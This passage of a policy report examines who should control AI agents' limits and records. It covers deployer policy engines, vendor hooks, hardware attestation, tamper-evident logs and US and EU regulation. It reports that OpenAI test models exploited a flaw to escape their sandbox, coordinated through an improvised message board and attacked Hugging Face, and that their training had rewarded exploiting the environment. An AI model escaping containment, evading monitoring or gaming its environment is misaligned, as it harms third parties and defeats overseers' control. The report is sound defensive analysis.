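Errico reports no measurements of a working system. AARM doesn't yet define the format of the messages between vendor and customer, so a deployer with three vendors might have to build three connections. Its rules on failure are also slightly inconsistent. The general requirements ban any mode that lets actions bypass the policy check, but under the section on vendors, they need only offer blocking on timeout as an option. A deployer would have to make sure it was switched on.

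The larger obstacle is that vendors must agree to build the hooks. Errico observes that they have little incentive to do so until customers ask, and that customers find it hard to ask without a standard to point to.

### How far the vendor's hooks reach

A policy engine can rule only on the requests it receives. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* identifies seven points in an agent's work where an engine could step in. In the factory example they would look like this:

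| Point | What the agent or runtime is doing |
|---|---|
| 1. Plan formation | The agent plans to compare quotes, pick a supplier and place an order |
| 2. Context retrieval | It fetches quotes and contract data |
| 3. Tool selection | It chooses the tool that creates orders |
| 4. Argument generation | It fills in the supplier, quantity and price |
| 5. Action commit | The order is about to leave for the purchasing system |
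| 6. Output return | The purchasing system's confirmation comes back to the agent |
| 7. Audit emission | The runtime seals the record of the action |

Every runtime exposes the fifth point because the tool call happens there. Few expose the first, and support for the second, third and fourth is inconsistent. The paper says that an engine with access only to the fifth point provides a fraction of the design's protection.

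The fifth point is also the last one where the engine can stop an action before it happens. A check there is often enough for a single order, since the supplier and price are visible by then. It is less useful against the split purchase. An engine that checked the agent's plan could reject both orders at once, but one that checks only tool calls receives the second order after the first has gone out. The factory would then have to cancel the first order, if the supplier allowed it. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

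The hook also has to cover every route to a tool. If a hosted agent's hook had a gap like those in Claude Code's sandbox and GitHub's firewall, requests that went through the gap would never reach the deployer's engine, so its rules could not stop them. Errico accepts that protection against bypass depends entirely on how well the vendor builds the hooks.

When a vendor offers no hooks, Errico suggests putting the check in the tool instead. The factory owns its purchasing system, so it can make that system reject unapproved suppliers and hold large orders, whether a person or an agent submits them. This is probably the best protection available for purchases, and many companies already have similar checks for their staff. It doesn't help when the agent uses a service the deployer doesn't run, such as a public website.

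### Whether deployers would write worse rules

Many deployers may be bad at managing their own policies and records. A company that makes the basic mistakes NVIDIA's AI Red Team found may well write poor policies too. A vendor can hire specialists and give every customer the same tested defaults.

Wang replies that vendors should set a floor, a minimum set of safeguards for everyone, and that deployers should add their own rules on top. An action would then have to satisfy both. A floor can catch general mistakes, such as letting an agent send passwords to an unknown address. If someone enters a purchasing limit of EUR 50,000 instead of EUR 5,000, however, the floor can't catch it, because the vendor can't know which figure is right. Such errors are a weakness of deployer control, but handing the rule to the vendor would not fix them.

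Some rules are hard for anyone to write. Koch suggests enforcing a rule while the agent runs only if the software has the relevant facts in advance, the rule is precise and needs little judgement, and a later review would come too late. The approved-supplier rule and the spending limit meet these conditions, but a requirement that the agent rank suppliers fairly does not. A deployer that replaced it with something a computer can check, such as always choosing the lowest price, could end up enforcing a different rule from the one it wanted. Koch would leave fairness to the design of the ranking, regular audits and human review.

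Rules can also be too strict. If the factory required approval for every order, the manager would soon approve them without reading them, a problem Errico lists as unsolved. Koch's method has not been tested in the field, and none of these papers compares deployers' rules with a vendor's defaults on the same work. Vendor templates that deployers can adjust seem a sensible compromise, especially for smaller companies.

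### What the vendor can still misreport

A vendor could agree to follow the factory's decisions and still misreport what it did. Suppose the engine rejects an order, but a bug in the runtime sends it anyway and the vendor signs a receipt showing that nothing happened. The receipt would be false despite the signature. Errico calls the customer's reliance on the vendor's hooks a significant trust assumption, one that isn't needed when the deployer controls the network, the code or the machine.

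The deployer is still better off than if the vendor held the only record. Its own engine can store each request it receives and each answer it gives, so if the factory refused an order, the vendor would find it harder to claim later that the factory had approved it. The factory can also compare the receipts with its purchasing system's log. An order in that log without a matching approval would reveal either a gap in the hooks or a false receipt. This comparison is possible only because the order ended up in a system the factory owns. If the agent had sent a confidential price list to an outside website, the factory might have nothing to compare the receipt with.

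Leaving the records with the deployer creates a similar problem for everyone else. A factory that had approved a bad order would have a reason to delete the evidence, and a regulator would have only the factory's word that the log was complete. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* reports 2,000 trials in which one record was deleted from a log whose entries were cryptographically linked. The links alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions. They missed deletions of the last record, because no later entry pointed to it. Adding a regular signed statement of the latest entry raised detection to 100%, but an outsider could rely on that statement only if the factory could not suppress or replace it.

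## The case for proof that does not rely on the operator's word

A customer who doubts a vendor's log needs evidence that the vendor could not have edited, just as a regulator does when it doubts a factory's log. One answer is to let outsiders check which software ran and what it recorded, using proof that holds up even if the operator is lying.

The operator controls almost everything an outsider would normally rely on. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) points out that whoever hosts an agent can swap its model, change its inputs, or write a message and present it as the agent's. It cites developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and others accused of altering outputs to advertise tokens or approve salary payments. These few cases don't show how common such tampering is. But operators have the most reason to cheat when money or blame is at stake,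 which is also when outsiders most need an accurate account of what the agent did.

The parties often have good reasons to refuse an inspector, even though letting one in would be simpler. A developer may want to keep an agent's instructions secret, and a model's maker won't hand over its weights, the numbers that make up the model. An auditor may not want to reveal the test questions, because the maker could use them to cheat. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem. Cryptographic proof could let each side keep its secret while the other checks the result, and less would depend on who performs the audit.

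### How attestation works

The main tool is the trusted execution environment (TEE), often called an enclave, a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the host operating system never holds, and detects tampering with that memory. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code the enclave loaded.

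Attestation relies on hashes, which are short, fixed-length values that a computer calculates from data of any size. The common SHA-256 method produces a 32-byte hash, and changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash.

Suppose the factory tells the regulator that its policy engine enforced the EUR 5,000 limit. The regulator could check which engine was running as follows:

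1. **Publish.** The factory publishes the engine's source code and the instructions for building it. The regulator builds its own copy and calculates the hash it should have.
2. **Measure.** When the factory starts the enclave, the hardware calculates a hash of the code it loads. This hash is the measurement.
3. **Sign.** The engine creates a new pair of keys inside the enclave. The hardware then signs a statement containing the measurement, the engine's public key and a random number that the regulator has just sent, which stops the factory from reusing an old statement. The factory should be unable to extract the hardware's signing key.
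4. **Check the signature.** The regulator follows a chain of certificates from that signing key back to the hardware maker.
5. **Compare.** The regulator compares the measurement with the hash of its own build. It also checks that the firmware is up to date and that the enclave is not in debug mode, which can expose its contents.
6. **Accept.** Only now does the regulator accept results signed with the engine's key. A company that wanted to send the enclave a password or a private model would also wait until this point, then encrypt it so that only the attested program could read it.

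To tie one particular answer to the program, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, add another hash to the signed statement:

*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

Here *x* is the input and *r* is the response. If the operator changes the response afterwards, its hash no longer matches *d*.

Large models usually run on a graphics processor (GPU), which needs its own attestation. On systems that combine Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs, the verifier checks a signed report from each, and the GPU releases its encryption keys for the session only after the signatures pass. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured an average of 1.16 seconds to attest such a machine, which is a short delay once per session but a long one if repeated before every action.

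If the factory loads its spending limit from a separate file after launch, the measurement covers the engine but not the limit. The factory could then pass the check while running the genuine engine with a limit of EUR 50,000. To prevent this, the published build has to include the rules, or the engine has to hash them and report the result.

Attestation measures the software at launch, but an agent that downloads packages and writes scripts keeps changing what runs. Attesting the small, stable program that checks the agent is therefore more practical than attesting the agent's whole workspace.

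### Logs that reveal tampering

Attestation covers the code, so the log needs separate protection. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = Hash(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash. Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, but a toy version works the same way. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new entry, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The table starts from zero and logs orders for EUR 7,200, EUR 450 and EUR 1,300. In the last column, someone has changed the second order to EUR 45.

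| Order | Calculation | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,200 | 31 × 0 + 7,200 = 7,200 | 221 | 221 |
| 450 | 31 × 221 + 450 = 7,301 | 322 | 914 |
| 1,300 | 31 × 322 + 1,300 = 11,282 | 315 | 721 |

If the factory changes only the order, the entry no longer matches its stored hash of 322. If it also replaces 322 with 914, the third entry no longer matches its stored hash of 315, because the correct hash is now 721. The factory can recalculate the whole chain, but then the last hash changes, and anyone who kept a copy of the original 315 will notice. The protection depends on someone outside the factory holding that last hash.

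The toy version is easy to cheat, since a different order, for EUR 1,447, would also produce 322. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a match for SHA-256.

A chain is inconvenient for checking a single entry, because the operator has to hand over every later entry as well. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, remains. With four entries, A to D, an auditor who has C needs only the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, hashes the result together with D's hash, hashes that result together with the combined hash of A and B, and compares the final hash with the root.

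Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. A tree of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels of pairing, so the proof for any one entry takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a Merkle tree so that one hardware attestation can cover a whole batch of records. The hardware signs the tree's root, and each party checks its own record without seeing anyone else's data. Jin and colleagues measured about 98 milliseconds per attestation, so without batching, attesting a million records one after another would take more than 27 hours.

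### Events that nobody logged

Neither attestation nor a tamper-evident log can show an event that nobody recorded. If the factory places an order outside the agent's usual route, the attestation is still valid and the hashes still match, but the order isn't in the log. A gap in the entry numbers would reveal a deleted record, but an unbroken sequence doesn't prove that the factory recorded everything.

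An outside custodian can help with part of this. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that an agent's operator sign a record of every action with serious consequences, such as a payment or a contract, and send it to an independent party. This custodian would keep the records in a log that nobody can delete from or reorder, and would have to show every auditor the same version. The factory could no longer delete the record of a bad order after submitting it, but it could still fail to submit the record. The document is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and is not itself a standard. This version expires on 15 October 2026.

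The factory could go further by giving the purchasing system's password only to an attested program that logs each order before sending it. The agent could then not place an order without leaving a record, as long as nobody kept another copy of the password. This works for systems that require a credential, but not for public websites that accept messages without one.

### Proving which guardrail or model ran

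Many developers say their agents have guardrails, programs that screen messages or tool calls for unsafe content. A user who reaches an agent over the internet can't tell whether the guardrail is running. Jin and colleagues built Proof-of-Guardrail to address this problem. The developer places an open-source guardrail in an enclave with a wrapper program that passes the agent's inputs, responses and tool calls through it. The hardware measures the guardrail and the wrapper, and the developer then loads the private agent. Users can therefore check the guardrail without seeing the agent's instructions.

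The researchers tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. They changed the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the response 100 times, and verification caught every change. A correct implementation should pass these tests. The researchers did not test attacks on the hardware or the wrapper.

Running inside the enclave made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25–38% slower. In one test, the average response took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Generating the attestation added about 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost about 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, or 18.5 times as much, because the enclave has to hold its whole system in memory.

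The bigger problem is that users may take the proof to mean the system is safe. One of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the researchers' test. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source guardrail to learn how to get past it, and the proof would still be valid. The experiment also reached Llama Guard through another company's online service. The attestation covers the wrapper code that calls the service, but users still have to trust the service to run the right model. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety.

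Attestable Audits addresses a different risk, that a company could have one model tested and then give customers another. The maker encrypts its model, the auditor encrypts the test, and each sends its part to an enclave that both have checked. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test. When a customer sends a question, a second enclave checks that it has loaded the same model. The customer receives the answer with evidence that it came from the model that earned the published score.

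Schnabl and colleagues tested this with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta. Their enclave could not use a GPU, so it produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 for a GPU running the uncompressed model. A 500-token answer would take the enclave about four and a half minutes. The enclave itself accounts for little of the delay, since the same number of processor cores produced 2.04 tokens per second without it.

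Each token cost 2.2 times as much with the enclave as on an ordinary processor without it. The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but by its own prices that ratio is for the processor without the enclave. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on a GPU, or about 48 times as much.

Newer hardware has made much of that penalty avoidable. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that protected GPUs responded 21–30% more slowly than unprotected ones. The penalty varies widely with the workload. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports less than 1% for a large model with long inputs, while Tinfoil (2026), a vendor, measured penalties from about 1% to more than 100% on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. The penalty is large when the system switches often between models, because it has to decrypt each one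 as it loads. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) found that unprotected GPUs handled 45–70% more work under those conditions.

### When the model belongs to someone else

Many agents call a model on another company's servers, so the deployer cannot put the model in its own enclave. Grigor and colleagues' VET system covers such agents by allowing a different kind of proof for each part of the agent. A public identity document lists the agent's model and tools and how to check each one. The combined proof can withstand only attackers that all the individual proofs can withstand.

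One method is a proxy, an attested program that sits between the agent and the outside service and certifies the messages it passes on. The proxy is fast, but it handles messages in readable form, so a leak from its enclave would expose the agent's prompts and passwords.

In the other method, a Web Proof, a separate notary vouches for messages it cannot read. The agent's host and the notary run the encrypted connection together, and neither can complete it alone. The notary signs a cryptographic commitment to the exchange, and the host can later show an auditor the model's answer while hiding its own password.

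The researchers measured the average time per message with short, fixed-size prompts:

| Model | Direct call | Attested proxy | Web Proof, first message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |

Web Proofs slow down over a conversation because the agent resends the whole transcript each time, and the overhead depends on the length of the transcript rather than the size of the model. Long coding sessions would slow down most. Grigor and colleagues suggest summarising older messages to keep the transcript short. They also built a trading agent that uses the proxy for public market data and Web Proofs for its decisions. Each decision took 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 when the agent used the proxy for decisions too. The extra 1.6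 seconds matters little for an agent that trades only occasionally.

Under VET, the host can still withhold answers it dislikes, delay them or present an old answer as new. Anyone who stole the notary's signing key could also produce false proofs, and the design assumes that the outside service is honest.

That last assumption matters when checking which model answered. A Web Proof can show that a reply came from OpenAI's server and that the server labelled it GPT-4o, but not that GPT-4o produced it. Attesting the deployer's side of the connection doesn't solve this either. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes an attested gateway that carried 30 live requests, with setup checks that took about 5 milliseconds each, but the model name in its records is still only a label. For stronger evidence, the vendor would have to attest its own servers.

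### A receipt for each model call

If vendors did this, customers would need a common format for the evidence. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), another IETF draft, published in July, proposes one. Each receipt covers one model call and contains hashes of the model's files, the request, the response and the enclave's attestation. The program in the enclave signs the receipt. The receipts described in the previous section, which customers might demand under their own policies, cover an agent's actions instead. The draft gives no figure for the delay AIR adds, but a typical AIR receipt is smaller than one kilobyte.

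The draft is unusually clear about how little a signature proves. It sorts the contents of a receipt by how an outsider could check them:

- An outsider with the original request and response can hash them and compare. The same goes for the model's files, if the outsider has a trusted reference hash.
- The enclave's measurements become evidence only after the outsider has obtained the full attestation and checked it.
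- The time, the model's name and the policy version are only statements by the program that signed the receipt.

Even a receipt that passes every check does not prove that the response came from the model. That also depends on what the program in the enclave does, so someone has to read its code. The attestation is usually made when the program starts, so it doesn't prove when a particular call took place. It covers only the main processor, not the GPU. So far, the draft's reference software can run the full check only on Amazon's enclaves. Tsyrulnikov also accepts that a public log can't be used to detect a receipt that the operator never submitted.

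### What each kind of evidence proves

A zero-knowledge proof needs no special hardware. It proves mathematically that a particular calculation produced a particular result, and it can keep the model and the inputs secret. Producing one is still very slow. In December 2025, Grigor and colleagues cited a time of about 15 seconds per output for LeNet-5, an image-recognition network with 61,000 parameters, whereas language models have billions. They put the general overhead at between 100 and 10,000 times the original calculation and found that even optimised systems could handle only models about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. This overhead makes the method far better suited to small programs, such as the factory's spending rule, than to large models.

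| Evidence | Which code ran | Which model answered | What was logged | Whether the action was wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The code loaded at launch | Only if the model runs in the enclave and the attested code checks its hash | No | No |
| Hash chain or Merkle tree | No | No | Entries have not changed since an outsider obtained the last hash or root | No |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The guardrail and its wrapper | No | One response and, if included, its input | No |
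| Web Proof | No | Which service replied, but not which model it used | One exchange with that service | No |
| Attestable Audits | The test and the program that ran it | The model that took the test | The score, and each answer given to a customer | No |
| Attested receipt | The code in the enclave, after checking the attestation | The model files that the code reported using | One request and response | No |
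| Zero-knowledge proof | The calculation it covers | The exact model, if it is small enough | That calculation's result | No |

The last column is the same in every row because a proof can show that the factory's engine approved an order under the published rules, but not that the factory needed twelve pumps. Someone who understands the work still has to judge the decision. Proof makes that judgement easier to trust, since the reviewer knows the rules and the record are genuine.

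### Broken enclaves and the chip maker

Researchers have broken enclaves several times. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects of a chip's work, while others tamper with its memory or extract its keys. This is a serious objection because physical attacks are easiest for whoever has the machine, who may be the operator the proof is meant to check. An operator that extracted the hardware's signing key could produce a valid attestation for code that never ran.

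An attack that only reads data from an enclave breaks its secrecy but leaves the proof valid, unless the data includes a signing key. Chipmakers can fix known flaws, and verifiers can then refuse attestations from chips with outdated firmware. These measures don't protect against unreported flaws, and auditors still can't be sure about older records from the affected chips.

Even so, cheating becomes harder, because an operator that could once edit a text file now has to defeat the chip's protections undetected. That probably deters a small company with a purchasing agent, but it is a much weaker deterrent for a government or a large cloud company with skilled engineers and its own data centres. Deployers can reduce the risk by renting the enclave from a company with no stake in the agent's decisions, so that the party with a motive to cheat has no physical access to the chip.

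The other objection is that the chain of signatures ends with a company, which in both Proof-of-Guardrail and Attestable Audits is Amazon. Amazon designs the enclaves and runs the data centres that house them. Jin and colleagues reply that a developer already using Amazon's cloud adds no new party to trust. That is true for the developer, but a user with no dealings with Amazon now depends on it.

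Attestation still requires trust, but in the chip maker rather than the operator. That can be useful, because a chip maker seldom cares whether a factory bought its pumps from an approved supplier, and a false attestation would put its business with every other customer at risk. This is less reassuring when the same company supplies more of the system. If a customer ran NVIDIA's OpenShell on NVIDIA's chips and relied on attestations that led back to NVIDIA, one company would have supplied both the agent's limits and the means of checking them.

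Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. Faking the result for everyone would require breaking every maker's hardware. But the model and the test questions would be inside every enclave, and breaking any one enclave could expose both. The approach suits a policy engine with public code much better than a model whose weights are worth stealing.

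## The case for legal oversight and the case for self-regulation

The arrangements described so far are voluntary. A vendor can refuse to build hooks for its customers' policy engines, and a factory can decline to send its records to an outside custodian. Governments could make such measures compulsory. In the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, both sides of that debate accept that agents need limits but disagree about who should set them and who should judge whether they work.

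### Safety as an engineering problem

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, is among the best-known opponents of broad new rules. He argues that a company can't rely on a model to police itself, so it needs barriers outside the model, and that building them is a job for engineers (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents*, 2026). He says he isn't against all regulation, but he calls the recent demands for it a "distraction".

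The Trump administration takes a similar view. After meeting AI executives in September, the president said he was "seeing tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*. The administration has also opposed state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have made developers of the largest models publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but White House officials wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that they were "categorically opposed" to it, and the bill died in that chamber.

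Huang's argument has considerable merit. Only a working sandbox can stop an agent from escaping, though a law can punish the company afterward. Engineers can also fix a flaw within days, while a legislature may take years to amend a law.

But better engineering protects people only if companies use it. A lab can leave a sandbox off, write a lax policy for it, or ignore its alarms. Huang also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Tom's Hardware notes that broad restrictions on AI would probably reduce NVIDIA's sales, and NVIDIA also sells the engineering remedy.

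### Why critics want outside rules

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that if state agencies aren't responsible for safety, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are policing themselves, and that their conduct has made this hard to accept. Any safeguard that slows agents down reduces the profits of the company behind them, while outsiders suffer part of the harm when a safeguard is missing.

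The critics' best evidence is OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised a second alert, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The attack came two weeks later. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

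This case counts against the view that safety is mainly an engineering problem. The monitoring worked and produced a warning, which people with a test to finish judged tolerable. Better barriers might have stopped the agents anyway, but the case also shows what can happen when nobody outside the company knows about a warning.

OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. It published that finding itself, which counts in favour of self-regulation. But it did so after the victim had made the attack public, and it decided what to include.

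### Delangue's demand for agent traces

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants to take that decision away from the companies. Jacobs (2026) reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that he began with a voluntary request in July, asking OpenAI to release complete traces of what its models did during the attack and to provide $100 million of computing power for work on defences. By the time OpenAI published its report in August, he wanted a law requiring companies to publish agent traces that show what the engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web.

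A victim can reconstruct only part of an attack alone. Hugging Face used an AI model on its own systems to review more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions and learned what had happened on its servers. It could not see the instructions the agents had received or what they had done inside OpenAI beforehand. Clubic's *Première cyberattaque menée par un agent autonome* compares the traces to an aircraft's black box, which goes to investigators after a crash rather than staying with the manufacturer.

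The comparison supports part of Delangue's proposal. Investigators need the recording, but they can publish their findings without publishing all of it. A full trace may contain passwords, customers' data and a working method of attack. Jacobs adds that releasing the traces would probably expose how OpenAI's systems behave with their safeguards loosened. Giving the full trace to an investigator and the victim, and a redacted version to the public, would keep most of the benefit of releasing it.

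A law would also need a threshold for which incidents it covers. Tom's Hardware cites an Axios report that leading labs are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of them from testing. Without a threshold, few researchers would read that many traces, and the important ones would be hard to find.

The company under investigation would also produce the trace. A legal duty to publish would therefore work better alongside a duty to deposit hashes of the log with an outsider as the agent runs.

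### What the current rules require

The table below covers two laws and two voluntary federal documents. The EU uses "systemic risk" as a category for the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in it.

| Rule | Who is covered | What they must show | To whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, without undue delay; adequate security for the model and its physical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher |
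| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million | A safety framework; serious safety incidents within 72 hours | The public for the framework, the state for incidents | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | The six companies that signed | That their controls and monitoring work as intended | An internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board | None |
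| Federal key practices, 16 October 2026 | Mainly organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Incidents and near-misses, if they choose to share them | Federal agencies and, where appropriate, the public | None |

Article 55 has a gap that matters for the Hugging Face case. Its duties apply once a company places a model on the market, The Next Web points out, but OpenAI says the main driver of the attack was an internal research model it had never released. The EU could therefore fine a company for failing to report an incident with a public model, while a more dangerous model still in testing might fall outside the rule.

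The security duty also has limited relevance to sandboxes. It concerns protecting the model and the equipment it runs on, for example from thieves who want the weights, while a sandbox protects everyone else from the agent. A regulator might regulate sandboxes through Article 55's broader duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the article does not prescribe a method.

Several states are considering audits. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. California lawmakers introduced two bills in 2025. SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and that developers who passed get some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules on their conflicts of interest. This addresses a weakness in SB 813, which is that developers would want to choose the most lenient certifier.

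The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the original text would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may proceed without her Republican co-sponsor.

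### What the Accord commits companies to

Google, Meta, NVIDIA, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). Each company promises controls to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team will check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess them, and an independent board committee will oversee the work.

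This goes further than many critics of self-regulation might expect, because it brings in an outsider and gives the results to directors instead of managers. It also accepts that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

The Accord's weakness is that it leaves unclear what the auditors will measure. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors could therefore be hired a month before the standards are in place. Each company might also have its own standards, which would make clean audit reports hard to compare across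 companies.

A further problem is who audits the auditors, a question Desai (2026) raises in *Schellman CEO*. Her firm sells AI assurance and could gain business from stricter rules for auditors, but lawmakers share her concern. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Utah representative Doug Fiefia told a debate in Washington in December that his state was considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors.

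The list of signatories also leaves out large parts of the execution layer. Neither Microsoft, which owns GitHub, nor Amazon, whose cloud runs many companies' agents, has signed. The laws also leave a gap, because they apply to companies that train very large models. A business that only hosts agents, running other companies' models in its own sandbox, may have no obligations under them.

### No standard for sandboxes or logs

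None of the four rules in the table specifies how strongly a sandbox must isolate an agent, which events a log must contain, or how a company must protect the log from alteration. The EU's separate rules for high-risk AI systems will require those systems to record events automatically, but they don't set a common format or require proof that nobody has edited the record. Auditors can test a developer's sandbox in an annual audit like the one in Illinois, but they need a standard to test it against.

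The closest thing to a technical specification is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST is the US standards institute, and the other two are the National Security Agency and the federal cyber security agency. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for model tests. It recommends:

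- a strict allowlist where possible, with all necessary network traffic passing through a monitored gateway;
- single-use infrastructure, which the operator discards after each job so that an agent can't leave anything behind for the next one;
- communication between agents only through intended channels;
- a way to block or shut down an agent quickly;
- controls designed on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them.

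The third item would have been relevant at OpenAI, where agents used an improvised message board to move around the network. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises later practices for handling the aftermath of an incident. Under these practices, operators should preserve the model's weights and the environment for investigators, and check that the logs, allowlists and shutdown controls work before restarting the agents. The company's own senior leadership decides whether to resume.

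This advice is sensible, and a company that followed it would avoid most of the basic mistakes that NVIDIA's AI Red Team found. But it is a loose standard, because two companies could both claim to have a monitored gateway even if one inspects every request and the other only counts them.

The agencies also define a "control incident" narrowly, as one where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. The statistics would therefore include an agent that leaks a customer's files on its own initiative, but not one that an attacker tricked into leaking them. Ordinary cyber security rules may cover the second case, but the deployer needs a sandbox that stops both kinds of leak.

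More detailed standards may follow. In November NIST published the results of a May workshop with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they asked for common formats for documenting incidents, better ways to preserve evidence, and contracts that specify when a vendor must notify its customers. These requests show that the work is still at an early stage. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute publishes an open-source sandboxing toolkit for people who test models. It describes a sandbox by the tools the model can use, its separation from the host computer and its access to the network. That would be a useful start for a standard, but the toolkit is software for researchers, and nobody is required to use it.

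The rules also do little to limit who controls the execution layer. None of the four prohibits a single company from running an agent, writing its policy and keeping its records. The Accord comes closest by calling for an outside auditor, but the company still hires that auditor. A vendor could do all three for a deployer and comply with every rule in the table, as long as someone independent reviewed its controls occasionally.

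### How each position holds up

The usual objection to legislation is that it falls behind the technology, and Article 55's treatment of unreleased models is a fair example. Lawmakers tied the duties to when a model reaches the market, and the attack came from an unreleased model. But this is a fault in how the duty was drafted. A rule that applied from the first risky test and covered near-misses as well as incidents would have required OpenAI to report the escape in May. An outsider might then have asked why the tests were continuing, though nobody can know whether that would have stopped the attack.

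A law can also stay general and leave the technical details to a standards body that updates them more often, but this is hard to do well while there are no standards to refer to. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued at the December debate that lawmakers should first define what an AI audit would measure. He has an interest in delay, but he is right about the order, because an audit against a vague standard would cost money and give customers false confidence.

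Schruers also warned that inconsistent state rules would burden smaller businesses most. Large firms can afford lawyers and auditors, so heavy regulation can protect them from competitors. The laws and bills described here mostly avoid this by applying only to developers of the largest models, and New York adds a revenue threshold. The objection would be much stronger against a law that made every small deployer audit its agents every year. Such a law would push small deployers towards the few vendors that could offer a certified product, giving those vendors more control over the execution layer.

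CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and as Broadband Breakfast notes, the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate is of little use for judging what a narrow duty to report incidents would cost.

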